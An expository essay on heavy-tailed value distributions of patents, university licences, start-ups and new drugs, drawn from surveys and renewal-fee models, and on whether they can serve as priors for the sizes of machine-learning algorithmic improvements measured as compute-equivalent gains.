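# Heavy-tailed value distributions of inventions, patents and scientific discoveries, and what they imply for the sizes of machine-learning improvements

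## Heavy tails and the measurement of algorithmic improvements

A small number of inventions, patents and scientific papers account for most of the total value or citations. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from private firms and universities. The top tenth accounted for between 48 and 93 percent of total returns, depending on the data set. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. Very large values occur far more often than they would under a bell curve, and they can dominate any sum or average.

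Machine-learning algorithms are inventions too. Developers can improve a language model by using more compute (the arithmetic operations that go into training it), by finding more or better data, or by changing the algorithm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a rough rate of 2 to 6 times per year for algorithmic efficiency, which means that the compute required for equal performance falls by that factor every year. That rate combines all the improvements in a year and doesn't show how large each one was. A total of about 3x could come from six improvements of 1.2x each or from a single improvement of 3x.

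If most inventions are worth little and a few are worth a great deal, the next machine-learning improvement will probably be small, with some chance of being very large. That chance depends on the tail of the distribution, where there are few observations. Patents and papers exist in the millions, so a forecaster would like to use their distributions to estimate the shape of that tail. Whether this is justified depends partly on the evidence and partly on the units, since people value patents in dollars and measure algorithmic improvements as multipliers on compute.

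### The Pareto and lognormal distributions

Two distributions come up again and again in this literature. The Pareto distribution, also called a power law, has a minimum value m, and above it the chance of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. With m = 1 and α = 1.5, about 3 percent of cases exceed 10 and 0.1 percent exceed 100, and every tenfold increase in size cuts the chance by a factor of about 32. Real data seldom follow a power law over their whole range, so researchers usually estimate the index from only the upper part. Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that the distribution has an infinite mean when the index is 1 or less. The average of a sample then keeps growing as the sample grows.

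A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm follows a normal curve. If that curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here σ does the work that α does for the Pareto, except that a higher σ means more inequality. The mean is always finite. Lognormals arise naturally when many independent factors multiply together, but Mitzenmacher (2001), in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, shows that small changes to such a process can produce a power law instead. A plausible story about how values arise therefore doesn't tell you which of the two to expect.

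The usual way to compare Pareto and lognormal distributions is to plot the chance of exceeding x against x on logarithmic axes. The Pareto gives a straight line with slope −α, while the lognormal curves downward, slowly at first and then more steeply. But as Mitzenmacher points out, a lognormal with a large σ can look straight over several orders of magnitude, which is often the full range of the data.

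Many papers use α for the exponent of a power law's density (the relative frequency of values near x), while others use it for the tail index. The density of a Pareto with tail index α falls as x to the power −(α + 1), so a density exponent of 3 means a tail index of 2. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) uses α for the density exponent, so the typical range it gives, 2 to 3, corresponds to tail indices of 1 to 2. Misreading a density exponent of 3 as a tail index of 3 makes a one-in-10,000 chance of exceeding a hundred times the minimum look like one in a million.

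### How much the top tenth holds

Shares of the total are easier to picture than exponents. For a Pareto with index above 1, the top tenth of cases holds

0.1^(1 − 1/α)

of the total. To get this, note that the fraction of cases above x is (m/x)^α and the fraction of the total value that they hold is (m/x)^(α − 1), then eliminate x. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, applies the same formula to the populations of US cities. The density exponent there is 2.30, so the tail index is 1.3, and the largest tenth of cities should house about 59 percent of the people.

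For a lognormal the top tenth holds

Φ(σ − 1.28)

where 1.28 is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds one time in ten. The formula follows from the lognormal's Lorenz curve, the share of the total held by the bottom fraction p of cases, which *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ). With σ = 1.5 the answer is Φ(0.22), or again about 59 percent.

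The two examples have similar thresholds for the top tenth of cases but very different ones further out in the tail. The table shows the value that a given fraction of cases exceeds, as a multiple of the median.

| One case in | Pareto, α = 1.3 | Lognormal, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 119 | 103 |
| 1,000,000 | 24,200 | 1,250 |

The Pareto and lognormal distributions are hard to tell apart at one in a thousand but differ by a factor of about 19 at one in a million, so a top-tenth share is a decent summary of inequality but a poor guide to extremes. The shares in Scherer and Harhoff aren't enough to show which distribution the data follow. Their range of 48 to 93 percent corresponds to tail indices from about 1.47 down to 1.03 if the data are Pareto, or to σ from about 1.2 up to 2.8 if they are lognormal.

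### Estimating the tail index

Fitting a straight line to a log-log plot, by eye or by least squares, is an unreliable way to estimate a tail index. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with a tail index of 1.5 and fitted a line to their log-log histogram. The slope implied an index of 1.26 because the bins at the far right were noisy. A maximum-likelihood formula gave almost exactly 1.5.

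That formula is equivalent to the Hill estimator, the standard tool in this field. In words: take the k largest observations, average the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest of the k, and invert the average. With the observations in descending order, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₖ, this is

α̂ = k / [ln(x₁/xₖ) + ln(x₂/xₖ) + … + ln(xₖ/xₖ)]

This estimator works because the logarithm of a Pareto variable, measured from its minimum, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, where α is the tail index. Suppose the five largest values in a sample are 40, 12, 8, 5 and 4. The logarithms of their ratios to 4 sum to 4.32, and dividing the number of values, k = 5, by this sum gives an index of 1.16. A common variant uses k − 1 instead of k and gives 0.93. A Pareto distribution has an infinite mean when its index is 1 or less, so the two versions disagree about whether the mean is finite, and five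 observations are too few to settle it. The standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of k, so an estimate of 1.5 from 25 observations has a standard error of about 0.3.

The analyst also has to choose k. A small k makes the estimate noisy, and a large k includes observations from the body of the distribution, where the power law may not hold. Chen and Wang describe the usual practice of plotting the estimate against k and looking for a flat stretch, often with k at 1 to 5 percent of the sample. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, found this plot less revealing than an alternative version unless the data come from a Pareto distribution.

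Lognormal data have no true tail index, but the estimator still returns a number. For the lognormal with σ = 1.5, a large sample would give about 1.4 from the top tenth of observations, 2.0 from the top hundredth and 2.4 from the top thousandth. An estimate that rises with the cutoff like this is a warning sign that the tail may not follow a power law, but readers can't see the rise if only a single index is published.

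Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing the estimate by testing whether a power law fits the data at all, then comparing it with alternatives such as the lognormal. They applied this procedure to 24 data sets for which others had proposed power laws. Some were consistent with a power law and others were not. Passing the test shows only that the data are compatible with a power law, and they may also be compatible with a lognormal.

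### Compute-equivalent gain and log gain

Machine-learning improvements are hard to compare because they are measured in different units. One technique adds ten points on a mathematics test, while another lowers the error in predicting text. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed converting all such improvements into compute. Suppose the old method trains a model with compute C, and the new method performs better with the same C. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute the old method would need to match the new method's performance. If the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5x.

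Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, make the comparison in the other direction, measuring how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one. The two measures agree when the gain is the same at every scale. If the gain grows or shrinks with training compute, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a single multiplier gives the gain at only one level of compute.

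*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) proposes a language model that reuses computation from the previous position in a text. At fixed model size, the ordinary version needs 1.38 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model trains on) to reach the same loss, the standard measure of prediction error. But the new version takes 1.253 times as much compute per token to train, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1.38/1.253, or 1.10x. Even this modest gain depends on holding model size fixed, because using the extra compute to train a larger ordinary model works about as well.

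The choice of performance measure can matter even more. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language benchmarks. A 3,900x improvement in one narrow skill and a 1.10x improvement in general text prediction do not belong in the same histogram, even though they formally share a unit.

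Successive compute-equivalent gains multiply, so it is convenient to work with their logarithms, which add. The log gain of an improvement is the natural logarithm of its compute-equivalent gain. Successive gains of 1.2x and 2x, for example, have log gains of 0.182 and 0.693, which add to 0.875, the log gain of a 2.4x improvement. The doubling contributes 79 percent of the combined progress, and it would take nearly four improvements of 1.2x to equal it. Adding log gains assumes that the second improvement works as well after the first as it would have alone. Gundlach and colleagues found that combinations of real training improvements deliver less than the product of their separate gains, so summing log gains from separate experiments tends to overstate progress.

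Taking logarithms also changes how heavy the tail is. If multipliers follow a Pareto distribution, log gains follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. If log gains were Pareto, the multipliers would have an infinite mean at any tail index. Anyone who applies a tail index from patents therefore has to specify whether it describes multipliers or log gains, because the results differ greatly.

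### What a usable prior requires

A prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, here the size of a future improvement, before specific evidence about it arrives. The prior still matters after an experiment because experiments are noisy. Suppose log gains across new ideas are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, and a small training run measures each with an error of standard deviation 0.2. An idea that tests at 1.5x then has an expected log gain of only 0.08, or about 1.08x, so most of the measured gain was probably luck. A heavy-tailed prior would also discount ordinary results but leave very large ones nearly intact, because a real breakthrough would be a likelier explanation for them than an unusually large error.

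Internet companies face this problem when they test changes to their products. Under the rule in Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), a company combines its prior with the test result using Bayes' rule, and adopts the change if its expected quality exceeds its cost. The shape of the prior also affects which experiments are worth running. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that a few large experiments are best when the tail is not too fat, and many small ones are best when it is very fat. Tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing showed extremely fat tails. That prior was well grounded because it came from the same kind of change, at the same company, as the changes it was meant to predict.

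A prior for algorithmic improvements built from patents is usable only if it describes compute-equivalent gain or log gain. Most of the older evidence concerns private value, what an invention is worth to its owner, which depends on the size of the market as well as on technical merit. Halving the cost of a billion-dollar training run saves a hundred times as much as halving the cost of a ten-million-dollar one, though both are 2x gains.

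The cases used to form the prior must also resemble the case being predicted. "The next improvement" might mean the next idea a researcher tries, the next one published in a paper, or the next one developers adopt, and these surely differ in typical size because failures drop out along the way. This selection does limited harm if sizes follow a Pareto distribution, because removing everything below a threshold leaves a Pareto distribution with the same index. However, the remaining data no longer show how often an attempt clears the threshold. A lognormal distribution changes shape when truncated this way.

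Finally, the shape of the distribution has to stay the same over time. Observational studies usually infer algorithmic progress as the growth in capability that added compute doesn't explain, and they represent it with a single multiplier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this model is wrong when improvements help more at larger scales, and it suggests that developers may have found such improvements because they were scaling up. If so, a distribution of gains from a decade of rapidly growing training runs could be a poor prior for a period in which compute stops growing, even if every gain was measured correctly.

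## What patents, licences, start-ups and new drugs earned, from surveys and accounts

The most direct way to find out what an invention was worth is to ask its owner or look at the accounts. Scherer and Harhoff's range of 48 to 93 percent came from eight data sets that used a mixture of the two.

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, surveyed patent holders and obtained usable values for 772 German inventions and 222 from the United States. All had German patents applied for in 1977, and their owners had paid renewal fees totalling 16,075 marks per patent until the patents expired in 1995.

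The survey asked owners for the lowest price at which they would have sold the patent to an independent buyer in 1980, had they known the profits that would follow. *Private and social functions of patents* (Gambardella, 2023) reproduces the question and the answer ranges, which run from 40,000–100,000 marks to more than 50 million. A seller would have had to pay the buyer for permission to keep using the invention. The price therefore includes the profits from the invention itself as well as the benefit of keeping rivals out, so it is higher than a value inferred from renewal fees.

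According to the answers, the top tenth of the German patents held 88 percent of the value, and five of the 772 patents, all in the class above 50 million marks, held 54 percent. Gambardella assigns each of those five a value of 75 million and gets an average of 4.4 million marks for the whole sample. But at 75 million each, the five would hold only about 11 percent of the total, so their actual values must have been far higher. One was worth around a billion marks. The average therefore depends heavily on the values assumed for these five patents. The American results also depend on such an assumption, but less so. The top tenth holds 81 percent of the value if the patents in the open-ended top class averaged $200 million, and 85 percent if they averaged $250 million.

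The sample also leaves out every patent whose owner stopped paying renewal fees. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* (Harhoff, Narin and colleagues, 1999) found that later patents cited full-term patents significantly more often than those that lapsed early, which suggests that the survey covers the more valuable patents. Including the lapsed patents would add many cases but probably little value, so the top tenth of all patents would hold more than 88 percent of the total value.

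### Licences, start-ups and drugs

The other data sets rely on financial records instead of owners' opinions. Two cover royalties from university licences, counted in "bundles" of related patents. One is for Harvard from 1977 to 1995, and the other is for six research universities in each year from 1991 to 1994. Two more cover American venture capital firms' gains and losses on start-up investments made between 1969 and 1988.

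For the stock-market sample, Scherer and his co-authors followed $1,000 invested in each of 110 high-technology companies that first sold shares to the public (an initial public offering, or IPO) between 1983 and 1986. The drug data come from Henry Grabowski and John Vernon, who estimated the present value of profits on new drugs sold in the United States.

The table gives the results from Scherer and colleagues. σ is the parameter of the lognormal distribution that would give the same top-tenth share, which equals Φ(σ − 1.28). The slope is their least-squares estimate of the tail index from roughly the most valuable quarter of cases, or the top 81 for the German patents.

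| Data set | Cases | Share of top tenth | Equivalent σ | Right-tail slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 2.46 | 0.87 |
| US-origin patents | 222 | 81–85% | 2.2–2.3 | 0.43 |
| Harvard licences | 118 | 84% | 2.3 | 0.71 |
| Six universities, by year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 2.7–2.8 | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups, Venture Economics | 383 | 62% | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Start-ups, Horsley Keogh | 670 | 59% | 1.5 | 0.90 |
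| IPOs, value in 1995 | 110 | 62% | 1.6 | 0.82 |
| Drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.4 | 1.22 |
| Drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.2 | 1.36 |

The data sets differ partly because they count different things as one case. A patent covers a narrow piece of technology, while several patents may protect a single drug and a start-up may sell several products. Unlike Harvard's figures, the six-university figures use one year's royalties at a time. This may exaggerate inequality, because a licence that earned its money in other years looks almost worthless.

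The drug figures probably err in the opposite direction. Grabowski and Vernon applied the same profit margin to every drug's sales, so if the best-sellers had higher margins, as Scherer and colleagues think plausible, profits were more unequal than the table shows. Grabowski and Vernon's data also cover only drugs that reached the market. In *Returns on R&D for 1990s New Drug Introductions*, Grabowski, Vernon and DiMasi summarise the earlier results by saying that the top tenth of these drugs took close to half of the market value. Someone choosing between untested compounds faces a much more unequal distribution, because most of them will earn nothing.

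### Why the lognormal fitted best

For the German patents, Φ(σ − 1.28) = 0.88 gives σ − 1.28 = 1.18, so σ is about 2.46. In a lognormal distribution with that σ, the average patent is worth about 20 times the median one, and one patent in a hundred is worth more than 300 times the median.

Only the two drug samples have slopes above 1. The others would have infinite means if their tails were truly Pareto, but a slope below 1 doesn't show that the tails are Pareto. A lognormal with σ = 2.46 has a finite mean, yet a line fitted to its top tenth would have a slope of about 0.9, close to the 0.87 for the German patents.

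Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, compared three candidates on the patent survey data, using graphs and maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters under which the observed data would be most probable). The Pareto had one free parameter, the lognormal two and the Singh-Maddala distribution three. The last of these has the form

P(X > x) = [1 + (x/b)^a]^(−q)

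with a, b and q all positive. It can curve through the middle of the data, but for very large x it turns into a power law with tail index aq. The lognormal fitted best.

The Pareto distribution fit badly because the plots on logarithmic axes bent downward wherever Scherer and colleagues had individual observations, while a Pareto distribution would give a straight line. The Singh-Maddala curve can bend, but its extra parameter and power-law tail did not make it fit better than the lognormal.

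This is decent evidence about the shape of patent values over the range observed, but weaker evidence about the far tail, where a sample of a few hundred patents has almost no observations to compare. Scherer (1998), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, had earlier looked at most of the same data sets, with preliminary results for the German patents, and found that some were close to lognormal and others were Paretian.

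Patents that affect each other's value can also produce the bend. Scherer and colleagues generated three sets of 200 values from a pure Pareto distribution with an index of 0.5, then adjusted each value by random fractions of its neighbours' values, as if some patents supported each other and others competed. The plots became distinctly curved, but the curve was slight when only positive effects were allowed. So if competing patents are common, the underlying values could follow a Pareto distribution even though the data look lognormal, and the survey cannot rule that out.

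### The PatVal survey of European inventors

A later survey, PatVal, had about ten times as many cases. Its researchers contacted the inventors of 27,531 European patents from the mid-1990s in six countries and got answers covering 9,017 (Gambardella, Giuri and Mariani, 2005, *The Value of European Patents*). The inventors estimated the lowest price at which the owner would have sold the patent on the day it was granted, had the owner known then what was known by the time of the survey in 2003 and 2004. They chose from ten price ranges, the lowest under 30,000 euros and the highest over 300 million, with each boundary roughly three times the one before.

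*The value of European patents*, a journal article by Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen on the same data, estimates a mean of 3.1 million euros, a median of 397,000 (both exact figures as reported by Gambardella) and a mode of a few thousand. The researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the class midpoints, then derived the mean value by assuming a lognormal distribution, rather than averaging the answers. The ratio of mean to median implies a σ of about 2.03, which would give the top tenth of patents 77 percent of the total value.

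The lognormal assumption fits poorly at the highest values, judging by the published share of patents in each value class. Inventors valued 32 percent of patents above 1 million euros, 7.2 percent above 10 million and 1.5 percent above 100 million. Each tenfold increase in the threshold therefore cuts the number of patents above it by a factor of between 4 and 5, as in a Pareto distribution with an index of about 0.66. Under a lognormal with the published mean and median, the number would fall by a factor of about 6 between 1 million and 10 million euros, and about 17 between 10 million and 100 million. That lognormal would also put 0.06 percent of patents above 300 million euros, compared with 0.77 percent by the inventors' estimates.

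The average depends heavily on that top class. If every patent in it were worth 300 million euros, the class minimum, and the others were worth the midpoints of their classes on a logarithmic scale, the average would be about 6.3 million euros, twice the published figure. The top class would hold over a third of the total value.

Either the values of European patents have a fatter tail than a lognormal, or some of the 60 to 70 inventors who chose the top class overvalued their patents, perhaps out of pride. A few careless answers would be enough to make the tail look that fat. PatVal also deliberately oversampled important patents, including those that others had cited or legally opposed, so the shares in each value class do not represent European patents as a whole.

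Gambardella and colleagues checked inventors' estimates against those of the applicant organisation, usually given by a manager, for 354 French patents. The two distributions were similar, though inventors' estimates were slightly higher on average. The two estimates were within one value class of each other for about two-thirds of the patents and within two classes for almost 90 percent. Nobody in either group chose the class above 300 million euros, so the comparison doesn't test the answers that affect the average most.

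Agreement within one class is loose, because one class covers a factor of about three. The published counts imply a correlation of only about 0.5 between the two sets of answers. Two distributions can look alike even when the individual answers differ a lot, and random errors make both wider than the distribution of true values.

The covariance of the inventor's and the manager's answers measures the variation in true value alone if their errors are independent of each other and of the true value. Using this covariance on the French data lowers the estimate of σ from about 1.9 to 1.3, and the top tenth's share of total value, assuming a lognormal, from 73 to 52 percent. The correction would be too large if a badly informed manager guessed close to the average, and too small if both misremembered the patent in the same way. Still, it suggests that errors in the answers could account for a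 good part of the inequality in survey values.

The survey answers may be noisy. Surveyed values rise with a patent's citations, references, claims and countries of application, but these four indicators together explain only 2.7 percent of the variance in the working-paper version of the journal article *The Value of European Patents*. The rest may come from errors in the answers, or from differences in value that a patent document doesn't show.

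The surveys also depend on memory. The German owners had to reconstruct profits going back to the late 1970s, and the PatVal inventors looked back roughly six to eleven years. Gambardella and colleagues preferred to ask inventors partly because organisations probably remember their successful patents better than their minor ones, while inventors tend to remember all of theirs.

About 45 percent of the PatVal patents belonged to groups of patents that depended on each other technically or in value, which makes the price of a single patent ambiguous. If a product needs two patents, the owner could lose the whole product without either one, and so might reasonably name the product's full value as the price of each. Adding the two prices would then count the same profits twice.

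A follow-up survey, InnoS&T, dealt with double counting by asking for the value of each whole set of connected patents. Gambardella gives a mean of 10.5 million euros and a median of 591,000 per set, or 4.6 million and 338,000 when divided by the number of patents. If values are again assumed to be lognormal, σ is 2.4 per set and 2.3 per patent, both higher than in PatVal. Double counting therefore doesn't seem to explain why patent values are so unequal, although these figures also rely on inventors' estimates.

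### Random growth and the size of the prize

One explanation for a lognormal distribution is the Gibrat process, named after the French economist Robert Gibrat. A starting value V₀ is multiplied by a new random factor in each period:

V_T = V₀ × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × ε_T

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the factors are independent and none dominates, the central limit theorem makes the sum approximately normal, so V_T is approximately lognormal. Its σ grows with the square root of the number of periods, so companies with identical prospects become increasingly unequal through luck alone.

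Scherer and colleagues tested this on their IPO companies, whose share prices had an average monthly standard deviation of 18.6 percent. They simulated 100 companies that all started at $1,000 and grew by an average of 1.03 percent a month, with random variation of that size. The most valuable tenth held 31 percent of the total value after two years and 67 percent after ten. Among the real companies, the top tenth held 62 percent in 1995. The logarithms of the real companies' values were also statistically compatible with a normal curve.

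The formula predicts a σ of about 0.186 × √120, or 2.04, after ten years. In a very large population with that σ, the top tenth would hold 78 percent of the value. The simulation gave less because a sample of 100 companies will usually include few of the rare, extremely valuable companies that a large population would contain. The same problem affects the smaller samples in the table, so their equivalent σ is probably too low. For example, the initial search for IPOs missed Microsoft, in which a $1,000 stake grew to $129,958. Including it would have added almost a quarter to the $534,580 total for the other 110 stakes.

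With Microsoft included, the real tail was also fatter than the simulated one. The slope for the top quarter of surviving companies fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995, while the simulation ended at 1.00. The difference could arise if large companies kept growing because they were already large, but Scherer and colleagues found only modest evidence of such momentum, mostly in a few companies such as Microsoft. They also warn that luck can look like momentum. In the simulation, past growth had no effect on later growth, yet three of the top four companies at ten years were already among the top 13 at four years.

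A research project passes through far fewer stages than a share price, which receives a new shock every month. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his students collected success rates from 16 American companies. On average, a project had a 57 percent chance of meeting its technical goals, a technically successful project had a 65 percent chance of reaching the market, and a marketed one had a 74 percent chance of earning an adequate return. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of 27 percent.

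These probabilities produce far less inequality than the table shows. Scherer and colleagues drew three random probabilities for each of 156 simulated firms, centred on Mansfield's averages, and multiplied their product by a fixed prize of 1,000. The top tenth of firms earned only 23.8 percent of the profits, and the right-tail slope was 4.33. With a fixed prize, no firm can earn more than 1,000, which is less than four times the average. If each stage is instead pass or fail, and the 27 percent of projects that succeed all earn the same amount, the top tenth of projects still earns only about 37 percent of the total. High failure rates can't explain the inequality unless the successes are also very unequal.

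In a more detailed simulation, Scherer and colleagues let firms race to introduce an innovation, divide the market according to who arrived first, and eventually lose it to newer technology. When they spread potential profits evenly between $100 and $1,000 a year, the top tenth of first movers earned 23 to 27 percent of the total. When they drew potential profits from the very unequal sizes of American manufacturing industries, and the number of competitors did not depend on the prize, the top tenth's share rose to 32 to 55 percent. The size of the available market was the best single predictor of what a first mover earned.

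The compute-equivalent gain from an algorithmic improvement does not include the size of the market. If market size produces much of the inequality in dollar values, a tail index or σ taken straight from the table would overstate the chance of very large gains. The simulations can't show how much to correct for this, because even the most unequal run fell well short of the 81 to 93 percent found for patents and university licences.

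## Patent values inferred from renewal fees

Renewal records show what patent owners did, whereas surveys of patent value depend on owners' memories and guesses. In many countries, the owner must pay a fee every year to keep a patent in force, and one missed payment cancels it permanently. Pakes and Simpson (1989), in *Patent Renewal Data*, assume that owners renew only if another year of protection is worth more than the fee. If so, the share of owners who renew at each patent age is evidence of what their patents are worth. Unlike the survey prices, this value covers only the extra profit from holding the exclusive right.

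### From drop-out rates to values

Suppose a patent's annual return starts at R₀ and shrinks by a fraction δ each year, while the fee at age t is Cₜ. The owner renews at age t if

R₀(1 − δ)^t ≥ Cₜ

Since returns fall and fees rise, a patent that isn't worth renewing this year won't be worth renewing later. Dividing the fee in year t by (1 − δ)^t gives the lowest initial return that justifies paying it. The share of patents renewed that year is therefore the share whose initial returns were above that level.

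Here is an invented example with returns that shrink by 10 percent a year:

| Age | Fee | Lowest initial return worth renewing | Share renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50 | $85 | 77% |
| 10 | $120 | $344 | 50% |
| 15 | $250 | $1,214 | 25% |
| 20 | $400 | $3,290 | 11% |

The first row shows that 23 percent of the patents started with returns below $85 a year. Another 27 percent started between $85 and $344, 25 percent between $344 and $1,214, and 14 percent between $1,214 and $3,290. The remaining 11 percent started above $3,290, but how far above cannot be inferred from their owners' payments.

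### A model with steady decay

Schankerman and Pakes (1985), in *Estimates of the Value of Patent Rights in European Countries*, applied this reasoning to British, French and German patents from the 1950s to the 1970s. They knew only how many patents owners renewed at each age, not which ones. They therefore had to assume a shape for the distribution of initial returns, and of the three they tried, the lognormal consistently fit best. With a lognormal and a constant decay rate, the share Dₜ of patents that have lapsed by age t satisfies

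Φ⁻¹(Dₜ) = [ln Cₜ − μ − t ln(1 − δ)] / σ

The estimate of σ thus depends on how strongly owners respond to fees. If few owners let their patents lapse when the fee rises sharply, initial returns must vary widely. For patents filed in 1970, Schankerman and Pakes estimated σ at 1.47 in Germany, 1.57 in the United Kingdom and 1.93 in France, with returns shrinking by 10 to 19 percent a year.

### Patents as options

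Owners often apply for a patent before they know what the invention is good for, so they may pay the fee just to keep their options open. Pakes (1986), in *Patents as Options*, built this into the renewal condition. An owner with current return r pays if

r + βE[V] ≥ C

where V is the patent's value next year, including the right to drop it then, and β is a discount factor, set at 0.9. Suppose a patent earns $20 this year and the fee is $50. If there is a 5 percent chance of finding a use worth $2,000 by next year, and otherwise the patent will be worthless, the option is worth 0.9 × 0.05 × 2,000 = $90. The owner should pay, even at a loss this year.

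Initial returns are again lognormal in this model, but each year the owner may discover that the patent is worthless, which is less likely if it already earns a lot. Otherwise, the owner may find a better use, with a new return drawn from an exponential distribution. If the owner finds nothing better, returns decay as before. The chance of a large improvement falls quickly as the patent ages.

Pakes estimates that in France 18 percent of owners found a better use for their patent in the first year and 6 percent learned that theirs was worthless. Average returns on the surviving patents rose from $380 to $1,415 in a year, and owners learned essentially nothing more after a patent reached age five. The option model fit better than one with steady decay, which predicted too few renewals in the early years and too many in the middle years.

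The table compares the two sets of estimates, in 1980 dollars. The top-tenth shares for steady decay assume that the lognormal continues through the upper percentiles that Schankerman and Pakes published.

| Country and model | Median | Mean | 99th percentile | Share of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, steady decay | about 850 | 6,656 | 101,743 | 82% |
| France, options | 534 | 5,631 | 66,515 | 69% |
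| UK, steady decay | 1,861 | 6,963 | 82,475 | 65% |
| UK, options | 1,517 | 7,357 | 65,075 | 56% |
| Germany, steady decay | 8,022 | 25,278 | 270,594 | 59% |
| Germany, options | 6,253 | 16,169 | 118,355 | 47% |

The rows cover slightly different sets of patents. The steady-decay figures are for patents that survived to age five, or age three in Germany, while the option figures start from age one. Pakes puts little weight on his British estimates because the first British fee fell due at age five, by which time the learning was over.

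German patents look more valuable largely because the German patent office was stricter. It granted about 35 percent of applications, compared with 93 percent in France, and the German data cover only granted patents. In Pakes's estimates, the mean value of a French patent is also about 35 percent of the German mean, as we would expect if applications in the two countries were equally valuable on average and the ones Germany rejected were worth nothing.

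In both models, most patents are worth very little. According to Pakes, the less valuable half of patents accounted for only 2 percent of total value in France and 7 percent in Germany.

### Technology fields and American patents

Schankerman (1991, *How Valuable Is Patent Protection?*) used the steady-decay model to compare four technology fields in France. The table gives his results for patents filed in 1970, excluding Japanese patents in electronics. The top-tenth shares come from a lognormal that Vigil and Zhang (2022, *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements*) fitted to Schankerman's 95th and 99th percentiles.

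| Field | Median | Mean | Share of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | $1,631 | $4,313 | 55% |
| Chemicals | $1,594 | $4,969 | 61% |
| Mechanical | $2,930 | $15,120 | 76% |
| Electronics | $3,159 | $19,837 | 80% |

Pharmaceuticals' last place is surprising, since surveys consistently show that drug companies rely on patents more than most. Schankerman attributes it mainly to France's regulation of drug prices, which would have lowered the value of all drug patents, especially the most profitable ones. If he is right, price regulation, rather than the inventions themselves, explains part of the difference between fields in how unequal patent values are.

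Vigil and Zhang report Barney's estimate, based on about 70,000 US patents issued in 1986, that the top tenth held 70 percent of the value and the bottom half 6.7 percent. In *The value of U.S. patents by owner and patent characteristics*, Bessen (2008) found that US patents were worth substantially more than the European estimates suggested, but only about 3 percent of what companies spent on research and development. Patents issued to small owners were worth much less than those issued to large corporations. A large company may be able to earn more from the same invention, so a patent's renewal value may not reflect its technical merit.

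### Why renewals don't identify the far tail

Renewal fees are small. In France, the fee for a nineteen-year-old patent was about $400, so an owner who paid it revealed only that another year of protection was worth at least that much. The data therefore can't distinguish a patent earning $500 a year from one earning $5 million, as Schankerman and Pakes acknowledge. Most of the total value in their estimates belongs to patents that owners renewed to the end, and the model assigns values to those patents by extending the lognormal curve.

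The invented fee schedule shows how much the average depends on that extension. A lognormal with a median of $344 and a σ of 1.87 matches all four renewal rates. It implies an average initial return of about $1,980, with three-quarters of the total coming from the 11 percent of patents above the last threshold. A second distribution follows the same lognormal up to $3,290 and then becomes a Pareto, with the slope given by the last two rows of the table. Its tail index is about 0.8, so its mean is infinite. Both distributions predict the same renewals, so adding more patents would not help to choose between them.

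The real estimates have the same problem. The two German medians in the earlier table are fairly close and come from largely overlapping data, but the 99th percentiles differ by a factor of 2.3. The gap is wider further into the tail: the most valuable of the 20,000 German patents that Pakes simulated was worth about $419,000, while the best of 20,000 draws from Schankerman and Pakes's lognormal would typically be worth about $3 million. Much of this difference probably arises because Pakes modeled new discoveries with an exponential distribution, which has a thinner tail than a lognormal. He cautions that many other models might fit the renewals equally well but have different implications.

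Schankerman and Pakes tested their extrapolation by re-estimating the model without the last one, two or three years of renewals. The French and German means moved by about 10 percent at most, while the British mean rose from $6,963 to as much as $9,176. This is mildly reassuring about the lognormal's parameters, but every version of the test assumes a lognormal, so it can't show whether values beyond the last fee follow one.

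The lognormal's better fit also helps little, because it describes only the range that the fees cover. Even within that range, the Pareto fit marginally better in some of Schankerman's comparisons. He rejected it because its other parameters made no economic sense. They implied, for example, that higher fees lead to more renewals.

His results for Japanese electronics patents show how fragile the extrapolation can be. Owners renewed these patents at unusually high rates, so more of their value lay above the range that renewal fees can measure. Including them raised the mean for electronics from $19,837 to $68,502, with a standard error of $134,208.

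Renewals are therefore good evidence for a prior that most inventions are worth little, but they don't reliably show how often very valuable ones occur. A tail index or 99.9th percentile taken from a renewal study depends mostly on the distribution the researcher chose.

### Adding family size, sales and surveys

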